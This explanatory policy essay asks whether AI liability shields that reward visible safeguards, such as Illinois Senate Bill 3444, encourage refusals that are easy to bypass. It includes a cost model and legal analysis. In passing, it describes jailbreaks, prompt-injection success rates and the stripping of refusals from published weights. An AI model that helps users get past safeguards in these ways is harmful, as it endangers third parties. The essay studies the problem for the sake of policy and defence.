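# Do Liability Shields for Visible AI Safeguards Reward Easily Bypassed Refusals?

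## Liability, safeguards and three ways to earn legal protection

A liability shield, or safe harbor, is a legal rule that removes or limits a company's duty to pay for harm if the company meets stated conditions. Some laws and bills offer this protection to AI developers, who can meet some of the conditions just by having safeguards or publishing documents about them. A safeguard is a technical measure or process meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. Users most often encounter safeguards as refusals, in which a chatbot declines to answer.

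Suppose two chatbots receive the same plainly worded request for help with a weapon, and both refuse. A persistent amateur can get the first to comply within a few minutes, while the second withstands hours of attempts by people who break such systems professionally. A law that only requires safeguards to exist treats the two alike, although the second presumably cost more to build, so it might steer developers toward the first. No AI liability shield of this kind has been in force long enough to study its effects, so the evidence has to come from statutory text, incentives, tests of safeguards and the record of older laws that offered legal protection on similar terms.

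### What an injured person must prove

US tort law, which courts have built up case by case, determines when one party must compensate another for an injury. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. According to a primer on AI negligence in Lawfare, a legal-policy publication, the plaintiff only has to show that each claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. A second Lawfare article adds that the duty of care does not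 come from a contract, so a developer owes it to strangers whom its system foreseeably endangers as well as to its customers.

Strict liability applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbor's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbor pays, however well he built the fence. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that courts mostly reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities and many claims about defective products. Whether an AI model counts as a product is still an open question in state courts. If it did, and the rule were fully strict, the developer would pay for any harm that got past its safeguards, and no court would need to judge how good those safeguards were.

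Recklessness falls between negligence and intent. The standard definition, which Rapp, in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, takes from the Restatement of Torts (an influential summary of American case law), is conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm. Rapp complains that courts have never applied it consistently. Reckless indifference can expose a defendant to punitive damages on top of compensation. A legislature can also write a shield that protects developers from liability for negligence but not for recklessness. Under such a shield, much of the dispute would be over what the developer knew about the weak points in its safeguards.

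Causation is the difficult part of claims about AI. A plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness itself caused the harm, not just that the developer was careless and the model contributed to an injury. Suppose a developer skipped a round of safety testing and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff must show that the missing tests would have made a difference, perhaps by delaying the release or prompting a fix. Ramakrishnan reports that another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, thinks the opacity of AI models may make this difficult to establish and that strict liability should therefore replace negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts routinely relax the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for instance, a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident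 more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. It is unclear how far judges will apply such precedents to chatbots.

The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness, a requirement called proximate cause. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this requirement is hard to apply to language models, because a developer cannot predict which particular false or harmful output a model will produce in response to a new input. When a user gets past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent), the developer can also argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. In California, under Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct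 a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation. An attack that an amateur finds in minutes hardly fits that description. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) similarly argues that the defense should cover only sophisticated jailbreaks, because it would be unconscionable to let developers set weak safety standards and then blame the user.

How well a safeguard works therefore already matters in ordinary negligence law. A jury considers it when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, whether a better safeguard would have prevented the injury, and whether to accept the developer's claim that the user was responsible. Depending on how the legislature writes it, a liability shield can either stop the jury from considering the safeguard's quality or let it continue to do so.

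### Four forms of shield

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes liability immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for measures such as outside audits and transparency disclosures. The extent of the immunity can vary.

Full immunity is the strongest protection. Once the developer shows that it met the condition, the claim fails, even if the plaintiff has strong evidence that the developer was careless. Immunity can still be narrow. The version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would block only tort claims over users' misuse of a model. It would still allow claims under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws, as well as tort claims over a developer's own use of its models.

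An affirmative defense also defeats the claim, but the defendant has to plead it and prove its facts. The California rule on extraordinary third-party conduct is one example, and Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) sets out a related one for intentional and criminal acts. In practice, immunity often differs in timing, because it can end a case before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents, while a defense that depends on disputed facts usually has to wait for the evidence.

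A rebuttable presumption is a court's starting assumption, for example that a developer took reasonable care, which the other side can overturn with evidence. According to the State Bar of Michigan's journal, a presumption shifts at least the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumed fact, and it is sometimes hard to say what else shifts. But a negligence plaintiff already has to show a lack of care, so a presumption that requires only some contrary evidence would change little in most cases. One that requires unusually strong evidence could come close to immunity. A presumption of reasonable care could also matter in the cases for which Ramakrishnan wants a new rule, because it would work against that rule. Under the rule, a model's plainly defective behavior would be enough to get a plaintiff to a jury, with no other proof of carelessness.

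A cap on damages leaves the whole claim intact but limits how much the developer must pay, so it helps the developer most when the harm is greatest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* raises the possibility of a safe harbor that does the opposite, protecting developers only when the harm is below a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage. It also suggests a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims as another substitute for a full safe harbor.

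The form of a liability shield and the condition for earning it are separate choices, and a lax condition does more damage under some forms than others. If a developer earns a presumption in its favor by publishing a document, an injured person can still rebut it by proving that the safeguards were easy to bypass, but that proof would not help if the document earned the developer immunity.

### What developers install, and who can see it

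Developers have four main kinds of safeguard. The earliest comes before training, when they remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training text so that the model never learns the subject well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found that this works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Filtering is also expensive, and errors are hard to avoid in such large datasets.

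The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. Developers reward good answers, penalize bad ones, and write their own attacks to train the model to resist them. They need examples of a failure to train against it, so attackers with new ideas tend to stay ahead. In an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite developers' own figures for prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to circumvent safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

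Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. The 2026 report rates them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of use so that the developer can cut off the people responsible. It can miss some kinds of misuse and hinder legitimate safety research.

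Filters and monitoring depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download a copy and run it without filters or monitoring. A person with modest technical skill can also remove the trained refusals. Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on models that stay under a developer's control "decidedly imperfect" but still substantial. Their strength varies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by attacking them, reported in December 2025 that the best-protected systems took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break, but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

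Because each safeguard has gaps, developers layer several, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This layering makes a system's overall strength hard to judge from outside, and people in different positions see different parts of it.

| Safeguard | What a user sees | What a judge can see | What a legislator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The refusal itself | Chat logs, and internal test results if the case gets that far | The refusal, by trying the chatbot |
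| Filters on inputs and outputs | A blocked answer that may look like any other refusal | Internal records, with experts to explain them | Whatever description the developer publishes |
| Account monitoring | Nothing, short of a warning or suspension | Records of flagged accounts | Whatever summary the developer publishes |
| Removal of training data | At most, a model that knows little about a subject | Training records, with experts to explain them | Whatever description the developer publishes |

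The judge is best placed to see how well a safeguard works, but only if the lawsuit survives long enough for the parties to exchange evidence, and immunity can prevent that. Legislators have to write the conditions for a shield in advance, with much less information. According to the 2026 report, developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards and monitoring, and policymakers have limited access to information about how well these measures work. A drafter in that position would understandably rely on things that anyone can check, such as a refusal or a published document.

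### Presence, process and performance

An insurer that offers a discount for securing a front door could set its condition in three ways. It could require that the door have a lock (a presence test) or that the householder lock it at night (a process test). Or it could hire someone to attack the lock with ordinary burglar's tools and give the discount only if the lock holds for ten minutes (a performance test).

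A presence test is a legal condition that an AI developer meets by having a safeguard or publishing a document about it. For example, Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers that publish a safety protocol. A process test requires the developer to carry out a stated procedure, such as red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would. A performance test requires a measured level of protection, for instance that skilled attackers fail to extract dangerous instructions within a set number of hours.

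Process tests and performance tests are easy to confuse when the required process involves testing. A developer that must red-team its model before release passes a process test by doing the red-teaming, even if the red team easily bypassed the safeguards. The same results would fail a performance test. Some process tests also require the developer to fix the problems it finds, which makes them more like performance tests but not equivalent, since somebody still has to decide how much fixing is enough.

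Each step up takes more work to administer. A clerk can confirm that a document exists. Checking a process requires records and someone who can tell a serious exercise from a perfunctory one. A performance test requires a tester, a method and a pass mark, and its results go out of date. According to the 2026 report, many leading models now resist most of the older, well-known jailbreaks, but researchers keep finding new ones. A score from last year may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists current jailbreaks. A pass mark can also encourage over-refusal, where models refuse legitimate requests, unless the test counts those refusals too.

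Tests based on documents or procedures would be adequate if these were reliable signs of protection, but there is little evidence that they are. The 2025 update cites an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 20 organizations that reported on their AI risk management under an international scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The controls may have worked, but a reader could not tell from the documents.

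### Refusal theater

Refusal theater means refusals that stop plainly worded harmful requests but give little protection against anyone who tries to get past them. The first of the two chatbots is an example. The term describes results, whatever the developer intended. One developer can produce refusal theater after years of honest work, because resisting determined attackers is an unsolved technical problem, or because it could afford only refusal training. Another can produce it knowingly. The two developers' test results may be identical, and the difference between them is a matter for the law of recklessness.

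Easily bypassed refusals still have some value. Many people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous are curious, careless or in distress, and many will stop when it refuses. A weak refusal may also have a strong filter behind it that stops attackers who get past the refusal, and calling that system easily bypassed would be wrong. Telling these cases apart requires someone to test the whole system by trying to break it.

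## How a shield changes what a developer builds

Whether a lax shield leads to weaker safeguards depends on what the developer would have built without it. A small cost model, with numbers invented purely for illustration, makes the argument easier to check.

### A developer with three options

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could contribute to a $1 billion harm. With no safeguard, it spends nothing and faces a 5 percent chance of the harm each year. If it only trains the model to refuse harmful requests, it spends $2 million a year and the chance falls to 4 percent. If it builds layered safeguards and hires skilled attackers to test them, it spends $20 million a year and the chance falls to 1 percent. Red-team tests give a better idea of what such protection costs than these hypothetical figures.

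Let q be the chance that the harm, if it happens, ends in a judgment that the developer actually pays. The developer chooses the option with the lowest total of safeguard costs and expected payments. In millions of dollars a year, the totals are:

- No safeguard: 50q
- Refusals only: 2 + 40q
- Tested safeguards: 20 + 10q

Without a shield, refusals are cheaper than having no safeguards once q passes 0.2, and tested safeguards are the cheapest option once q passes 0.6. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused (q = 1) would choose tested safeguards, which would cost it $30 million in total, compared with $42 million for refusals and $50 million for no safeguards.

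A presence test gives full immunity to any developer with a safeguard. Refusals then cost a flat $2 million, which is cheaper than having no safeguard whenever q is above 0.04. Tested safeguards cost $18 million more and bring no extra immunity, so the developer never chooses them. A performance test that only tested safeguards can pass is difficult to draft. If a legislature managed it, tested safeguards would cost a flat $20 million and would be cheaper than refusals once q passed 0.45.

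| Chance of paying (q) | No shield | Presence test | Performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.04 to 0.2 | Nothing | Refusals only | Nothing |
| 0.2 to 0.45 | Refusals only | Refusals only | Refusals only |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | Refusals only | Refusals only | Tested safeguards |
| Above 0.6 | Tested safeguards | Refusals only | Tested safeguards |

The presence test therefore helps where liability is weak. Between 0.04 and 0.2, it leads a developer that would otherwise have done nothing to add refusals, and expected harm falls from $50 million to $40 million a year. Between 0.2 and 0.6, it doesn't change the safeguards, but injured people lose their compensation. Above 0.6, the developer no longer builds the tested safeguards it otherwise would have, and expected harm rises from $10 million to $40 million a year.

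These thresholds depend on the costs. If tested safeguards cost $8 million instead of $20 million, a developer without a shield would choose them whenever q exceeded 0.2, and the presence test would do harm in all those cases. A lax shield does more damage when tested safeguards are cheaper, because more developers would have chosen them without the shield.

A shield can remove the incentive to build tested safeguards without granting full immunity. Tested safeguards cost $18 million more than refusals and cut the yearly chance of harm by three percentage points, so they are worth buying only if the developer expects to pay more than $600 million for each harm. A damages cap of $500 million would rule them out at any q. A presumption of reasonable care that halved every developer's chance of paying would also rule them out. But a presumption that plaintiffs could rebut by proving the safeguards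 were weak would still favor a developer with tested ones, so it could preserve the incentive to build them.

The model also simplifies by using the same q for every option. That suits strict liability, but in a negligence case better safeguards lower q. If tested safeguards always satisfied the jury, a developer that had them would pay nothing, so it would choose them once q passed 0.45, as it would under the performance test. In that respect, negligence law already works somewhat like a performance test that a jury applies after the harm.

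Negligence law can require more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case over a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the owner still lost, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak refusals just by showing that its competitors' were equally weak.

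### What determines the chance of paying

Nobody has measured q for AI harms, and it surely varies from case to case. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers' secrecy makes it hard to establish liability when something goes wrong. Contracts can lower q further for harms to customers. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell AI legal services often limit their liability in their terms of service.

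The difficulty of proving causation lowers q most when many people or systems contribute to the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms that arise from interactions among AI agents, because these harms are so hard to trace to one company. A jailbreak raises the related question of whether the user's act relieves the developer of liability. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse. Legislators can raise q directly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

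The law professor Steven Shavell made the classic argument that companies ignore any liability beyond their assets, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* applies it to AI startups. In the model, a developer worth $500 million would never choose tested safeguards, even if it were certain to lose in court, because they would be worthwhile only if it stood to lose $600 million. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability.

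The largest AI developers are much richer than that. In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many startups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, if the judgment did not frighten investors away. The leading startups have grown a great deal since then.

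Insurance helps victims collect, but if an insurer pays the judgment, the developer bears the cost only through its premiums. Those premiums encourage better safeguards only if the insurer can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Much of the largest risk is currently uninsured. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person said the figure was lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential claims. Trout adds that existing policies almost always exclude some of the worst outcomes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

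So q is probably highest when a wealthy developer's chatbot injures an identifiable user and the chat logs survive, and lowest when a startup's model contributes to a disaster that harms strangers. A presence test could weaken protection in the first case and might bring a small improvement in the second.

### How a weak safety floor can backfire

A weak rule can also reduce safety when it is mandatory and offers no legal protection in return. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, proved this for a game between two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

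The game starts when a regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, with strict penalties for falling below it. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level before the product goes on sale. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies split the revenue evenly. If the generalist adds safety g and the specialist adds s, the generalist earns (g + s)/2 − g² and the specialist earns (g + s)/2 − s². With no floor, each company does best by adding 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

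Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5, and requires nothing of the generalist. The generalist can now add no safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The product's safety drops to 0.49, the generalist's earnings rise to 0.245, and the specialist's fall to about 0.005, which is still slightly better than walking away. Without the requirement this tactic would have failed, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the generalist would have earned just 0.125.

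The drop can be larger: with an even revenue split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and the worst choice lowers safety by almost a quarter. Renegotiating the split does not solve the problem. In Laufer and colleagues' own solution to the example, the generalist takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the work, the specialist makes no profit, and safety is again 0.49. They also proved that in every game of this type where both companies share the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist backfires.

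Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25, so safety doubles and both companies are better off than with no regulation. A simple promise would not have achieved this, because each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the extra revenue, so it would be tempted to cut back. With the floors, each company can rely on the other to meet its requirement.

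The backfiring may not be general. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, used a richer model in which one provider sells to several competing businesses, and found that a weak floor on those businesses left safety investment unchanged while a stricter one raised it. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier game's result to that game's simplified costs and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so neglecting safety lowers what it can charge, whereas the generalist in the earlier game has already secured its share when it invests. Tsoy's result depends on perfect enforcement, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

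Unlike either kind of floor, which requires a company to reach a certain level of safety, a liability shield is an optional reward, and a presence test does not measure safety at all. The backfiring game has no accidents or lawsuits, and its generalist cuts back because another company has to make up the shortfall. In the cost model, the developer is the only company, and it cuts back because it no longer expects to pay for the harm. The game is useful mainly as a warning that a requirement below what companies already do can still change their behavior. It might apply more directly to a shield that protected the company behind a general-purpose model but not the businesses that build on it.

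### Other reasons to build real protection

The cost model assumes that developers respond only to the cost of safeguards and the risk of paying damages. Trout doubts that these are the industry's only motives, and suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for a major accident. If other pressures on developers are strong enough, a lax shield may do little harm.

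Business customers are probably the most likely to pay for safety. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The agency will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. In Tsoy's analysis, competition among the businesses strengthens this effect, although the provider may still spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The agency has much less reason to care whether a stranger can use the same model to plan an attack. Trout explains that markets are generally better at discouraging harm to customers than harm to third parties. In the case of jailbreaks, the paying customer may even want the safeguard to fail.

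Reputation has a similar weakness. Large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), and a public scandal over an easily bypassed safeguard could be expensive. But until then, refusal theater may earn almost as much trust as real protection, since buyers see only the refusals. Research that Trout reviews also suggests that reputation protects consumers less as competition increases. A disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so no single company gets the full benefit of preventing one.

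Companies also tend to underinvest in safety when competition is intense, fixed costs are high and each extra customer costs little to serve, according to Bengio and colleagues. AI development fits that description, although they found no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market.

Insurers could in theory inspect safeguards and charge less for the better ones. *Operational Agency* predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums that reward specific security measures. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before they offer cover. But EconoFact points out that insurers lack the reliable data on AI incidents they need to predict large losses. Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk altogether. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing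 as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the insurer Berkley's exclusion, which removes AI claims entirely from several kinds of business policy.

Insurance is the pressure outside the courts that a broad shield would most clearly weaken. A developer with immunity has little need for liability insurance, and its insurer has little reason to check its safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns against replacing liability insurance with a cruder substitute, such as blanket immunity for companies that obtain a certificate.

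Employees know more than outsiders about how well safeguards work, and they have some bargaining power. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so skilled staff can easily leave for a competitor. Trout cites November 2023, when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The episode shows that staff can force a company to act, but they were protesting Altman's removal and might not do the same over a weak safeguard.

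Regulators can act even when injured people cannot sue, unless the law that blocks those lawsuits also restricts regulators. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. How much pressure regulators apply depends on the rules they enforce, and companies try to shape those rules. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking exemptions for some of their main products. Regulators can also mistake paperwork for safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance.

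A shield can also encourage developers to build tested safeguards by excluding reckless developers from immunity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes conditional safe harbors that exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. In the cost model, assume that q is 0.8 and that a developer with only refusals loses immunity if the plaintiff proves recklessness. Tested safeguards are then cheaper only if plaintiffs would prove recklessness in more than 56 percent of the cases the developer would lose without immunity. That threshold is demanding because recklessness depends on what the developer knew.

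The exclusion may also discourage testing. A developer that never red-teams its model has no report showing that it knew its refusals were weak. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A legislature could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to red-team their models and keep the results to qualify for the shield.

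## Illinois Senate Bill 3444: protection for publishing a safety protocol

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have created a liability shield similar to the presence test in the cost model. AI developers could have avoided liability for certain catastrophes if they published two safety documents, followed one of them until they released the AI model, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on February 4, 2026, and it failed later that year. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is only six pages long, so much of its meaning depends on individual words.

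### Which models and harms it covered

The bill applied to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Anyone who had trained such a model could seek protection, including companies that publish their models' weights, even though people who download the weights can remove the refusals.

The shield covered only "critical harms." These had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through its own conduct, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

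With these limits, the bill would still have allowed many lawsuits. A family could have sued over a chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide. A company could probably have sued over a $1 billion cyberattack in which a hacker used a model to write the code, because a person directed the attack and no listed weapon was involved. Refusals matter most in the weapons cases, where someone has to get help from the model before any harm can happen.

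Oddly, the threshold also let victims sue for negligence if careless safeguards helped someone release a chemical weapon that injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. The private governance proposal with a $500 million ceiling would have done the reverse, protecting developers from claims over smaller harms but not larger ones.

The bill did not protect developers that "intentionally or recklessly" caused a critical harm. But it defined critical harms as those a model "caused or materially enabled," while this exclusion covered only causing. A developer whose reckless safeguards helped a terrorist could have argued that it had enabled the attack but not caused it. A court might well have rejected that argument, because the exclusion would then rarely apply in weapons cases. The bill also did not specify who had to prove recklessness or limit the shield to tort claims.

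### What the developer had to publish

The main document was a safety and security protocol, which had to give a "high-level summary" of seven subjects:

- how the developer tests for critical harms
- the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and what it might do when a model reaches them
- its mitigations, and how it assesses their effectiveness
- whether and how it uses third parties to assess risks or mitigations
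- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- how it will monitor a model that it deploys itself, and respond to harm
- how it decides that a model's new risks call for further assessment

A developer had to describe how it measured effectiveness, but it could choose any method and did not have to reach any particular result. It could accurately report that its staff typed several hundred harmful requests into the chatbot and counted the refusals. A chatbot with easily bypassed refusals might score almost 100 percent on that test. The clause on third parties was even weaker, because a developer could comply by disclosing that it used none.

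The bill also required the developer to have "adhered to" its protocol before release. This was the most demanding condition, since a plaintiff could defeat the shield by showing that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But developers wrote their own protocols, and a vague one is easy to follow. The condition also covered only what the developer did before release. A developer that promised to monitor its model and stopped a week after release would apparently have kept its protection, unless a court found that stopping was reckless.

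The second document was a transparency report, which the developer had to publish when it released the model. The report had to identify the model and summarize the assessment results and the steps the developer had taken to address any risks they revealed. An honest summary could have been informative, but a developer could qualify for protection however bad the results were and however small the steps.

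Developers could also make "appropriate" redactions to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help attackers. But the bill did not require developers to explain what they had removed, keep the full version or show it to a regulator.

### Other ways to qualify

A developer that had produced a similar protocol could qualify without meeting the publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements. These fall under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose AI. They could be stricter than anything in the Illinois bill, but the text did not make the shield depend on whether the developer complied with them after agreeing to do so.

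A developer could instead enter into an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, facilitate evaluations such as cyber and biological risk assessments, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The developer then had to certify to the state attorney general that it had such an agreement. A false certification would have violated the act, but the bill set no penalty.

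This was potentially the most useful condition in the bill, because government testers could have tried to break the safeguards themselves. But the developer would have qualified for protection whatever they found, even if the agency reported that it had bypassed the model's refusals in an hour. Other bills would tie protection to certification by an outside body, which can at least refuse to certify.

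Some developers may already have had suitable agreements. In May 2026, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* noted that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to test models before release, though the announcement later disappeared from its website. It is unclear whether those agreements met all of the bill's terms.

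A developer could also have qualified by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already had a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. If a court considered that law similar enough, a developer could have gained immunity in Illinois with documents it already had to publish in California, without doing any additional safety work. The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

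Finally, a developer did not need to publish either document for a new model if it did not "reasonably foresee" any material difference in capabilities or risks from a frontier model it had already evaluated. This would have spared developers from repeating the paperwork after every minor update. The word "reasonably" gave courts some room to question the developer's judgment. Because the comparison had to be with a model the developer had evaluated, the developer could not rely on a long chain of untested updates. Safeguards are a harder case because a new version with the same knowledge but weaker refusals is more dangerous, yet a developer that had not tested the refusals might not foresee the difference.

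### Would it have encouraged weak refusals?

The bill gave developers no direct credit for refusals. A developer could have qualified without any refusals by describing other mitigations, and could have failed to qualify despite excellent refusals if it published nothing. The recklessness exclusion also guarded to some extent against refusals that were only for show, at least when a developer knew its safeguards were useless.

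Suppose three models each help someone build a weapon that injures 200 people. The first developer learned from its red team that amateurs could bypass the model's refusals within minutes, but released it anyway. A court could find that reckless and deny the shield. The second developer tested only plainly worded requests, described that method honestly in its protocol, and never discovered how weak the refusals were. That looks like ordinary carelessness, so the victims would get nothing. The third developer spent months on red-teaming and built far stronger safeguards, but published its transparency report a week late, so it would have to defend those safeguards before a jury.

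Refusals could still have been valuable as evidence. A developer that released a dangerous model with no safeguards would look reckless, and adding visible refusals is a cheap way to make that accusation harder to prove. The cost model can illustrate this, since its $1 billion harm just reaches the bill's threshold for property damage. Let the chance of paying (q) be 0.8. Of the cases that plaintiffs would win without a shield, suppose they could also prove recklessness in half if the developer had no safeguards, in a tenth if it had only refusals, and in none if it had tested safeguards. Leaving aside the cost of the documents, the yearly totals in millions of dollars are:

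| Option | Without the bill | With the bill |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals only | 34 | 5.2 |
| Tested safeguards | 28 | 20 |

The bill would lead this developer to replace tested safeguards with refusals, as full immunity under a presence test did. The recklessness rates are invented, but refusals remain the cheapest option as long as their rate is below the 56 percent threshold calculated earlier.

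Defenders of the bill could reply that q is probably much lower for disasters of this size. If it were 0.3, the shield would deprive victims of compensation without changing the developer's choice of safeguards. Developers would also have remained liable for smaller disasters, and a safeguard that prevents an attack on 50 people may also prevent one on 500. That remaining liability would give developers some reason to build good safeguards, although it would exclude the largest potential judgments.

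Disclosure might also have helped plaintiffs. A transparency report that mentioned poor test results would help them prove that the developer knew its safeguards were weak. That could push a developer to fix the weaknesses it found. But it could also lead the developer to write vague summaries and run easy tests, and the bill required no particular test.

### Supporters, opponents and the rival bill

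OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, which Cunningham called "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer. Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026) that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability."

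The outside experts Munis interviewed were also critical. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. SB 3444 would instead have required proof of intent or recklessness, which Lior expected to be very hard to establish. Gabriel Weil, the advocate of strict liability, objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would widen developers' liability.

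Lior's comparison depends on courts treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which is far from settled. Even under ordinary negligence, the bill would have made a large difference, because plaintiffs could no longer have won by proving carelessness.

Anthropic backed a rival measure, Senate Bill 3261, whose safety provisions contained no liability shield. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required large frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish safety plans and follow them. Before deploying a model, a large frontier developer would also have had to install "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk," and it could not have deployed a model that still posed such a risk. This requirement was closer to a performance test than anything in SB 3444, although the words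 "appropriate" and "unreasonable" left the required level of protection undefined.

In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for OpenAI, wrote to the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the bill's liability safe harbor. Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards and had not commented on the safe harbor, and that some people had mistaken this silence for an endorsement. Transformer reported that OpenAI had also joined Anthropic in supporting a stronger bill, SB 315, which grew out of SB 3261.

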